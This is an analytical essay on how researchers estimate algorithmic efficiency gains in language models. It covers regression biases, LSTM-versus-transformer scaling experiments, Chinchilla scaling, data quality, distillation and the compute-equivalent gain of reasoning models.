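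If developers with unusually good algorithms also train on unusually large datasets, their models have low loss for both reasons. A regression that includes dataset size but not the quality of each developer's algorithms attributes the whole difference to data, so it overestimates how much data helps and underestimates algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best algorithms instead use less data, because they can beat their rivals without it, the regression overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill gives arguments for both patterns and does not claim to know which one dominates.

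To show how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the study's real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated a rate of 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on the assumed differences between developers, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

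As evidence about the real data, Whitfill compares two estimates of the data exponent: about 0.37 in controlled experiments with a fixed algorithm, and about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

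Taken at face value, the correction would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce the total gain over nine years to about 2.7x. That is very hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 6 to 17 months.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap between the exponents may be that the experimental exponent describes only the loss above an irreducible floor, while Ho and colleagues' main formula has no floor and fits one shallow curve to the entire loss. In Gundlach and colleagues' transformer curve, for example, the exponent is 0.093 above a floor of 1.9, but at a loss of 3.0 the total loss falls with compute as if the exponent were 0.034. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding a floor to their model barely changed the exponents. But the fitted floor was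 about zero, which would mean a large enough model could predict text almost perfectly. It seems more likely that their data can't locate the floor. Their own explanation is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter, one of the study's authors concedes that the assumption of equal algorithms is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still gives the study's central estimate as 3x a year, but with an interval, recalculated on updated data, of 1.5x to 64x. Those rates correspond to halving times of about 20 months and two months. (Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, which made little difference to the numbers.)

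The ninefold correction would not increase the transformer's share of the trend. The shallow exponents behind the trend estimate also convert the transformer's 4.6% lower loss into a 7.2x gain. If all of them were nine times steeper, that gain would shrink to about 1.25x. The trend would slow in the same proportion, so the transformer would still be worth about two years of it. Combining the slower trend with the 7.2x gain would be inconsistent, because the two figures assume different exponents.

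The transformer may be an example of the selection that Whitfill describes. For some years after 2017, some developers still published LSTMs, but those building the largest models had mostly switched to transformers. If better algorithms and larger datasets went together, the original fit attributed some of the transformer's advantage to data. Adding a transformer term should then lower the data exponent and raise the estimated rate of progress, and both happened in Ho and colleagues' results. The changes are well within the margin of error, but they suggest that the original fit underestimated past progress, the opposite of the ninefold overstatement.

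## Training old and new architectures side by side

Published results reflect both the quality of an architecture and the skill and budget of whoever used it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by training an old architecture and a new one on the same data. Gundlach and colleagues did this with the LSTM and the transformer, and used the results to estimate how much training efficiency improved between 2012 and 2023. In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, they estimated a 6,930x improvement. They lowered this to 3,360x in a 2026 revision, but their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML still has the older figure.

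An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and stores what it retains in a memory of fixed size. Learned gates control how much of that memory the network erases, updates and passes on. A transformer instead uses attention, which compares each token directly with all the earlier ones. It can make these comparisons for a whole passage at once, so developers can spread the training over many chips, whereas an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't capture this speed advantage because it measures the number of operations, not the time they take.

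### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model and measure how much worse it performs. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and the features that had become standard by 2023, swapped in older versions of those features, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of 200, so these are very weak models.

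Most of the gains were small. SwiGLU, a newer activation function, improved efficiency by 1.17x over its predecessor. Rotary encoding, a way of representing each token's position, improved it by 1.44x over the original transformer's method. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. The largest gains came from replacing plain gradient descent with the AdamW optimiser (1.67x) and from normalising the signals before each attention layer instead of after it (1.87x).

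These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four of the older features at once. If the individual gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33x. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product of the individual gains is 21.7x, while the measured gain was 7.9x. They attribute this to the parts of a design being suited to each other. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping single parts exaggerates what each one contributed.

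The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to many models, but when Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead, the gain was 2.7x, not far below 3.55x. Either way, the small-scale gains are much too small to account for the trend. Including rough factors from other research for better datasets, better tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network on each token, brings the total to about 76x. The 22,000x that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is about 290 times larger.

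### How the gap widens with compute

They looked for the rest in the slopes of the scaling laws. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text, and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design achieved at each level of compute:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Retro transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

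Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Nearly all of the change in the exponent came with the switch from the LSTM to the early transformer. Later refinements barely altered it, which is why Gundlach and colleagues treat their gains as constant. (Taken literally, even the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would roughly double the 1.33x gain between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.)

The growth of the transformer's advantage follows from the exponents. Suppose an LSTM trained with compute C_L reaches the same loss as a modern transformer trained with C_T. Then

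39.7 × C_L^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C_T^(−0.093),

so C_L is proportional to C_T^(0.093/0.067), or C_T^1.39. The compute-equivalent gain is C_L/C_T, which is proportional to C_T^0.39. A tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the gain by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. For each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, the same curves imply growth of 1.9x, as in the earlier example where the gain rose from 7x to 14x.

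The estimated gain over the LSTM is 77x at 2017 compute levels. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues use a frontier training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and get 352x. The 352x figure is for an early transformer with the balance between model size and data that was common before Chinchilla scaling corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues count that correction separately.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
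|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

Two innovations thus account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2x by regression and credited it with only about 20% of the total. If the experiments are right, the old trend already includes the transformer and consists mostly of its gain. The average over the period would then be very weak evidence of how often such advances occur, because most of it would come from one of them.

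The total of 3,360x is equivalent to a halving time of about 11 months over 11 years, and it falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations might explain the difference. But the 22,000x figure was itself an extrapolation, so comparing their total with it is a weak test.

### The same models against two baselines

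Gundlach and colleagues calculate how the efficiency of a mixture-of-experts transformer would appear to change if a developer never improved it but trained it with more compute every year. They assume a constant 2x gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, so there is no growth relative to that baseline. Relative to LSTMs, the gain grows by 63% a year. With the fitted exponents, that growth rate requires training compute to rise about 3.5-fold a year.

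In this example, nobody invents anything after the first year. Yet an analyst who uses LSTMs as the baseline would find that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 17 months, and might reasonably infer that researchers keep making discoveries. The breakthrough's effect appears gradually as developers scale it up with steadily growing compute, so the absence of a large jump in 2017 wouldn't show that the advance was minor.

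A forecaster can use either the transformer or the LSTM as the baseline and get the right answer, as long as they use the same one throughout. If compute rises tenfold, the modern transformer's curve predicts that the part of the loss above 1.9 falls by 19%. Measured against the LSTM, effective compute rises 24-fold, because compute rises tenfold and the transformer's efficiency relative to the LSTM rises 2.4-fold. The LSTM's curve is flatter, so it also predicts a 19% fall from that 24-fold increase.

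Applying the efficiency growth from the LSTM comparison to the transformer's curve counts the steeper slope twice, and here it would predict a fall of 26%. Over five years, growth of 63% a year compounds to an 11.5-fold gain in efficiency that a developer already using transformers would not get. Forecasters can easily make this mistake because published halving times come from data that include the old architectures, while the scaling laws used to predict new models come from transformers alone.

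### Extrapolating from very small models

The LSTM runs stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Nobody has checked whether LSTMs keep following the fitted line over that range. Epoch AI attributes the small scale to a lack of computing resources. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, data-centre chips from 2017.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter by making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and tilted the curve around that point, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Over 11 years, these totals correspond to halving times of about 15 and 9 months. When they kept the formula's coefficient fixed instead, the range was 17x to 2.16 million. This wider range is not a realistic measure of the uncertainty, because fixing the coefficient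 tilts the curve around a training run of 1 FLOP, which also changes the losses at the scales where the experiments measured them. In all scenarios, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together still account for most of the gain.

The statistical errors on the exponents are at most 0.001, much smaller than 25% of the gap. But they only measure how closely the points fit the curve, and the larger concern is whether the LSTMs were set up well. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, trying eight values at each of 11 sizes. They gave the LSTMs one layer because two did worse at every size, and left out dropout, a standard way of preventing overfitting, because it raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. But they acknowledge that more tuning at every scale might find a better curve for LSTMs, and that researchers needed years to work out how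 best to scale transformers.

Two details of the set-up could bias the comparison in opposite directions. During training, the LSTM passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could learn from the full sequence of 128, which may have handicapped the LSTM. But the experiments may also understate the transformer's advantage, because 128 tokens is roughly a paragraph. Developers train large models on much longer passages, where direct access to distant text should help more.

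Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether architecture changes the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. They also cite a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found little difference in how translation models improve with more data, even when some combined LSTM and transformer components. On this evidence, I think transformers probably do have a steeper slope, but any estimate of its size at frontier scale is close to a guess.

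Differences in slope also can't explain progress from one transformer to the next at a fixed level of performance. The remaining innovations together give a 2.6x gain. Over the six years from 2017 to 2023, that would mean a halving time of more than four years, whereas Ho and colleagues' direct comparisons, which all start from a transformer, give 6 to 17 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a similar case. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay attributes roughly 6x of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware and the remaining 100x to software, and guesses that better data was the largest part of the software gain. The experiments held the data fixed, so they would have missed any gain from better data.

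Epoch AI raises the related objection that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. An advance that helps only as compute grows can't explain that improvement.

### Other advances that depend on scale

Six months before the first version of these experiments, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguished two kinds of advance in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Compute-independent advances help about equally at any scale, while compute-dependent ones help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent and used the 2017 translation results to put its gain at 20x to 50x. The upper figure, like Hernandez and Brown's 61x, compares one transformer with an ensemble of older networks.

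Sanderson and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one technique at a time. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which they had classed as compute-independent, made the smaller model more efficient (1.8x and 1.9x). Two changes to attention, which they had classed as compute-dependent, made it less efficient (0.67x and 0.52x). In the larger model, the figures for the attention changes rose to 0.93x and 0.96x. Sanderson and colleagues take this improvement as support for their distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent techniques.

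However, the combined gain from the techniques classed as compute-independent fell from 3.5x to 1.8x as the model roughly doubled in size, so it varied with scale. The figures for the attention techniques also conflict with the reported losses. In the larger model, both techniques reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain of at least 1 under the study's definition. Correcting this would strengthen the case that the attention techniques depend on scale, but two model sizes are weak evidence for any trend.

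In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the study, credits compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. On a logarithmic scale, the study's estimates put their share at 86% to 89%, close to the 88% from the LSTM experiments. Josephson adds that nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and its derivatives, which leaves a very small sample for estimating how often breakthroughs happen.

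Mixture-of-experts may belong on the list too. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2x gain because the evidence on scaling was unclear. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a post announcing their paper, points to measurements that imply 3x when one-eighth of the network is active and 6x when one thirty-second is. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay by James Tillman, cites one estimate of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another of 20x at 10²⁰, both growing with compute. If the gain does grow with compute, the growth in the two-baseline example would be above zero against dense transformers but still zero against the developer's own unchanged design.

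### Progress when compute stops growing

Tillman asks how fast algorithms would have improved if training runs had stayed the same size. Using the first version's numbers, he compares a 21,400x efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at the frontier, where training runs grew, with a 155x gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the transformer, which can't happen again, so neither rate is an estimate of ordinary progress.

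This could make a forecaster expect slower progress in a world where compute is scarce. Tillman argues that it could also support the opposite expectation. If each new level of compute makes a different set of inventions possible, the gains from past inventions may not reliably predict the gains from the next ones. One reader of the announcement post concluded that software alone could not drive very rapid progress. Another replied that if two changes produced 91% of the gains, nobody can know what a third would do.

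Tillman also expects compute to make such inventions easier to find. At 2026 scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly overlook it. The timing of breakthroughs would then depend partly on how fast compute grows, whereas in the worked example with random jumps they arrive at a steady rate regardless of compute. If compute growth slowed, existing inventions would stop gaining value and new ones would be harder to notice.

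How much this distorts a measured rate depends on how often the analyst updates the baseline. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI software without additional chips, and whether estimates of past progress make this seem more likely than it is. He agrees that scale-dependent gains inflate the estimates but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months against their own recent methods.

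Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company would measure a gain of about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, it would test the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x, so the first measurement is modestly biased upward.

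The exponents measured in the LSTM experiments allow a rough check. If compute triples in a year, an innovation as scale-dependent as the transformer would inflate that year's gain by about 1.5x. This would happen only once, because the next year's baseline would already include the innovation. If the baseline were always the LSTM, the same inflation would recur every year.

Davidson's argument is therefore a much stronger defense of a rate that a company measures against its own recent models than of a historical trend that runs from LSTMs to large transformers. It also rests on a guess about what companies do internally. He asks them to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would show how much progress comes from new inventions and how much from old ones that help more as scale grows.

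## Chinchilla scaling and better data as parts of the trend

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the historical gain to two innovations. The second, Chinchilla scaling, corrected a mistaken rule for dividing a training budget between model size and the amount of training text, and involved no new network design.

### Two ways to divide a training budget

Because training compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that most extra compute should go into size:

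N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

With ten times the compute, a developer who follows this rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and uses only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow at about the same rate:

N ∝ C^0.5 and D ∝ C^0.5.

The Chinchilla loss formula has separate terms for parameters and data, A/N^α and B/D^β. At the best split of compute, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that if α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is nearly the same at every budget. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. With a constant ratio, ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many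 parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and a slightly different mix of training text, so the rule may not explain the whole gain.

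The older rule went wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues used one training length and one learning-rate schedule for all their models. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than if it had finished a schedule of the right length, so this made short training look worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small.

### Why the gain grows with scale

Under the older rule, the number of tokens per parameter is proportional to C^(0.27 − 0.73), or C^(−0.46), so it falls to about a third with every tenfold increase in compute, while the Chinchilla ratio stays constant. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute-equivalent gain from this, which gives the following values.

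| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under the older rule | Gain from switching to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 23 | 1.0x |
| 10²⁰ | 8 | 1.2x |
| 10²¹ | 3 | 1.8x |
| 10²² | 1 | 3.4x |
| 10²³ | 0.3 | 7.3x |
| 10²⁴ | 0.1 | 18x |

Switching rules gains nothing at the scale where the two roughly agree. At the 2023 compute level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3.7x gain from switching. Ho and colleagues had estimated 1.75x for models the size of GPT-2 and 4x for models the size of PaLM, Google's largest language model of 2022.

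The apparent agreement between the 3.7x and the 4x depends on scale. PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 200 times the 2023 level, and at that scale the formula behind the table gives about 26x. The formula assumes that developers followed the older rule exactly, which for PaLM would have meant 2.3 trillion parameters and 180 billion tokens. Google actually used 540 billion parameters and about 780 billion tokens. With the real sizes, the same loss formula gives a gain of 3.6x for PaLM, 3.9x for Gopher and 3.0x for GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues noted that researchers usually train smaller models for longer than the rule implies. So the practical gain was probably three to four times, and it had stopped growing by the time of the correction.

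A gain of that size equals 13 to 17 months of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, but their fitted rate should mostly exclude it. Their regression takes parameters and data as separate inputs, so when a developer rebalances them, the improvement is captured by the scaling terms rather than the date. The direct comparisons of models at the same performance level include the gain because they use only total compute. The total of 3,360x from the LSTM experiments also includes it. Without Chinchilla scaling, that total is about 900x, and the shortfall from 22,000x grows from 6.5x to 24x.

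### Whether a corrected mistake can recur

Chinchilla corrected a mistake, which can happen only once, and the correction can gain no more than the compute the mistake wasted. A forecaster who includes that gain in an average rate of progress and extrapolates the rate is assuming that current practice contains other, equally wasteful mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 because the mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Both reasons apply to any rule of thumb that researchers fit at one scale and then use at a larger one, so similar corrections could happen again. But one case is very weak evidence of how often they happen. Part of the gain from the 2022 correction only restored efficiency that developers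 had been losing as their budgets grew, so the field's net progress since 2020 was smaller than the correction makes it look.

Developers now deliberately exceed the Chinchilla ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more text than the ratio calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han estimate that frontier models exceed the ratio by up to 100 times. By the loss formula above, a model at 100 times the optimal ratio needs about five times as much training compute as an optimal one to reach the same loss. In a trend that counts only training compute, this choice would look like a loss of efficiency larger than the 2022 gain.

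### How much of the trend is better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute doesn't explain. Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to a larger dataset that is much closer to the skills that benchmarks test. Developers also pay heavily for such data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled examples and expert-written answers, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge calls the case "theoretically just vibes" and proposes to settle it with an experiment that tests old and new training recipes on both old and new datasets at a fixed compute budget.

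Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind. They took a model recipe and a public dataset for each year, from GPT-2 and OpenWebText (pages linked by Reddit users) in 2019 to OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered web crawl) in 2025. They trained combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Better data was worth 12.0x and better recipes 3.7x.

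Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because a data effect plus a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. In compute terms, however, the gains overlap a good deal. Multiplying them would give 44x, but going from the 2019 data and recipe to the 2025 data and recipe gained only about 15x over six years, which is 1.57x a year, or a halving time of 18 months. Data probably still has the larger share, but "12x from data" can't be added to a list of other gains.

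Other dataset comparisons find effects of similar size. Gundlach and colleagues cite tests of DCLM-Baseline, a 2024 dataset, in which most older web datasets were within 3x of one another in efficiency and the new one had a claimed advantage of 10x. Progress in data has therefore also come in jumps. In Patel and Han's results, the Pile did much worse on these benchmarks than OpenWebText, although it was newer and more varied.

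All of this evidence comes from small or medium-sized training runs, and data quality may matter less in large ones. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one needs so much text that strict filtering would force it to repeat the same pages many times. Forethought's essay on scale-dependent algorithms cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. If that holds at the frontier, filtering, unlike the transformer, helps most in small experiments.

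### Loss on a fixed text and scores on a benchmark

Millidge's argument is mainly about benchmarks, but the eight-month halving time comes from perplexity on Wikipedia and newspaper text. Training on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions helps much less with predicting old newspaper text than with answering benchmark questions. Byrnes makes this point in reply to a reader who assumed that the published rate included data improvements.

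Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured may still come from better data, but nobody has shown that most of it does. Fogelson, a co-author of the LSTM experiments, rejects the conclusion that data must account for the progress those experiments left unexplained, because they measure loss, and how loss relates to task performance is poorly understood. The claim that "most algorithmic progress is data" is therefore much better supported for recent benchmark scores than for the trend that includes the transformer.

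### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30x if it counts as algorithmic progress.

The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but someone has to reach that capability first without this reduction. A forecaster who wants to know when small developers will catch up should count the 30x reduction. It is irrelevant to when anyone will reach a new capability, unless stronger models' output also helps to train the next frontier model.

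Distillation can also make a sudden improvement look gradual. When a breakthrough improves the largest models, their output improves the smaller models trained on it over the following months or years, so the cost of reaching a given score keeps falling after the breakthrough. A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that distillation should give only a one-time gain, after which small models improve exactly as fast as their teachers. Byrnes agreed that the teachers drive the improvement, but replied that costs still keep falling because a better teacher lets a developer reach the same score with a smaller student.

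Epoch AI still doubts that distillation and better data explain the measured rates, because several studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and found very fast progress anyway.

### Byrnes's breakdown and the replies to it

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five kinds. The first is the core learning algorithm, where he counts the transformer and then a gain of less than 10x from everything since 2018, or about 30% a year. The second is methods that make long passages practical to process, which he thinks are important but has no number for. The third is optimisations for particular hardware, which can bring large gains but soon reach a ceiling, since no chip can be more than fully used. The fourth is better data, including distillation. The fifth is changes such as reasoning training and the ability to handle images, which he doesn't think are well described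 as efficiency gains.

As a check, Byrnes guesses that the roughly 100-fold software saving in matching GPT-2 breaks down into 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimisations and 8x from data. He says he is no expert and wrote quickly. Seven months later, Patel and Han ran an experiment that also started from GPT-2 and found gains of 3.7x from recipes and 12x from data, fairly close to his guesses.

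Some replies argue that Byrnes undercounts algorithms. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the LSTM experiments never tested, including an optimiser that gives about a 2x gain on its own. A co-author replied that the experiments stop in mid-2023 by design. The same commenter noted that Gopher, a 2021 model, reaches a given score on the common-sense test HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 need. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Neither explanation has been tested, but the example is hard to fit to any single trend line because the older model is more efficient.

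Another reply is that gains from better data and gains from better algorithms may not be separable. Reinforcement learning needs suitable practice problems, and those problems were of little use before the method existed, so it may be impossible to say which of the two caused the gain. Synthetic data presents the same difficulty, because better algorithms produce it.

The sharpest disagreement is with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4x a year. Amodei wrote that AI companies often find gains of around 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and "every once in a while very large ones (~10x)". If he is right, large advances do recur, and a long-run average is a better guide than the public record suggests. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to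 60%, they may record a 1.5x improvement that the growth in compute already includes. Amodei didn't list the 10x gains, so outsiders can't tell how many there were or whether any was as general as the transformer.

### What a smooth trend says about breakthroughs

Patel and Han's series starts after the transformer, and they looked for the best balance of model size and data for every combination, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor the Chinchilla correction contributes to the trend. Efficiency still improved by 1.57x a year. Steady progress evidently doesn't require regular breakthroughs. Many people filtering text, buying expert answers and adjusting training recipes will produce a fairly regular trend as long as budgets don't shrink.

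If most of the trend comes from work like Chinchilla scaling and better data, plus a few large advances, its smoothness is weak evidence about how often large advances occur. Six years without a large advance would produce much the same trend line as six years with one whose effects spread gradually through growing compute and distillation.

The two parts call for different forecasts. For the data work, a forecaster should look at spending and the supply of text. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and better selection can only help so much. They didn't test synthetic data, which might get around that limit, and they report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do much of this work by trial and error. At 1.57x a year, the gain over five years is about 10x, compared with 141x at a halving time of 8.4 months.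 The lower rate is probably too low for the frontier, since it comes from small models and leaves out new sources of data. But a forecaster who prefers the higher rate needs a reason other than the smoothness of the old trend to expect more large advances.

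## Reasoning models measured as a compute-equivalent gain

Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for another advance as large as the transformer. OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1, in September 2024. It did far better on mathematics and science tests than GPT-4o, the ordinary model that OpenAI probably built it on. Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match it. (Anson Ho was also a lead author of the study that found the eight-month halving time.)

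### From a test score back to training compute

Ho and Berg collected the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that gives an expected score for each amount of pre-training compute. They found where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided the compute at that point by the ordinary model's actual training compute:

CEG = S⁻¹(s) / C.

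Here S is the fitted curve, s is the reasoning model's score and C is the ordinary model's training compute.

The estimated gain depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model scores 50% and would score 75% with ten times the compute. A simple sigmoid then gives 90% at 100 times the compute and about 96% at 1,000 times. Near the top, a difference of six percentage points corresponds to a tenfold difference in compute, so a few lucky answers can change the estimate severalfold.

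### A gain of about tenfold

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9x. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and for other versions of o1 and its successor o3. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking", a long period of reasoning before the answer. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x.

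Very little of this gain came from extra training compute. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts, and accounting for that would only lower a 10x gain to about 8x.

At the halving time of 8.4 months, a tenfold gain equals about 28 months of algorithmic progress, compared with 24 months for the transformer's 7.2x gain. The full range of 1x to 100x equals 0 to 56 months. Ho and Berg consider the gain plausibly larger than the transformer's, "at least on these benchmarks". But this conversion applies a rate measured on predicting Wikipedia and newspaper text to a gain measured on exam questions. If algorithms improve faster on exam questions than on plain text, a tenfold gain equals fewer than 28 months of progress.

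Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had both. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and more than five percentage points better on most of the others. Reasoning barely helped with guessing where a photograph was taken or with writing fiction. Ho and Berg suspect that it helps most where a computer can check the answer, because such tasks give a clear training signal. One exception is a test of creative, open-ended answers, on which o1 beat GPT-4.5, an ordinary model that probably had more training compute. Benchmarks also consist mostly of questions with checkable answers, so reasoning may help with a smaller share of useful work than of benchmarks.

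The pairings are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The Claude comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, and any other improvement between the two would inflate the gain. Ho and Berg had too few data points to fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. DeepSeek's models are also hard to compare because its ordinary model, V3, was trained partly on output from an early version of its reasoning model, R1.

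Another error works in the opposite direction and makes the estimated gain from reasoning too small. Later GPT models had better pre-training algorithms as well as more compute, but on the curve the whole improvement counts as an effect of compute, so compute looks more effective than it was. Some test questions may also have been in the models' training data. The largest gains are relative to a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

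### Why the older trend cannot contain this gain

The eight-month trend can't include reasoning models, even in the weakest sense of "already counted", because its data end in 2023, before o1 was released. Ho and colleagues also deliberately left out post-training techniques, including better fine-tuning, search and prompting for step-by-step reasoning.

Adding newer models to the dataset wouldn't solve the problem, because the model can't write out its reasoning first in the standard perplexity test. A method that took a model from mediocre to excellent at math could leave its perplexity on a Wikipedia article unchanged.

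The older series tracks loss, while the 10x gain is measured on test scores, so we can infer little about reasoning models from the transformer's presence in that series. The rule against counting a breakthrough twice applies only within one series. There is no reason to add the 10x to a forecast of loss, but someone forecasting test scores can't assume that the loss trend already includes it.

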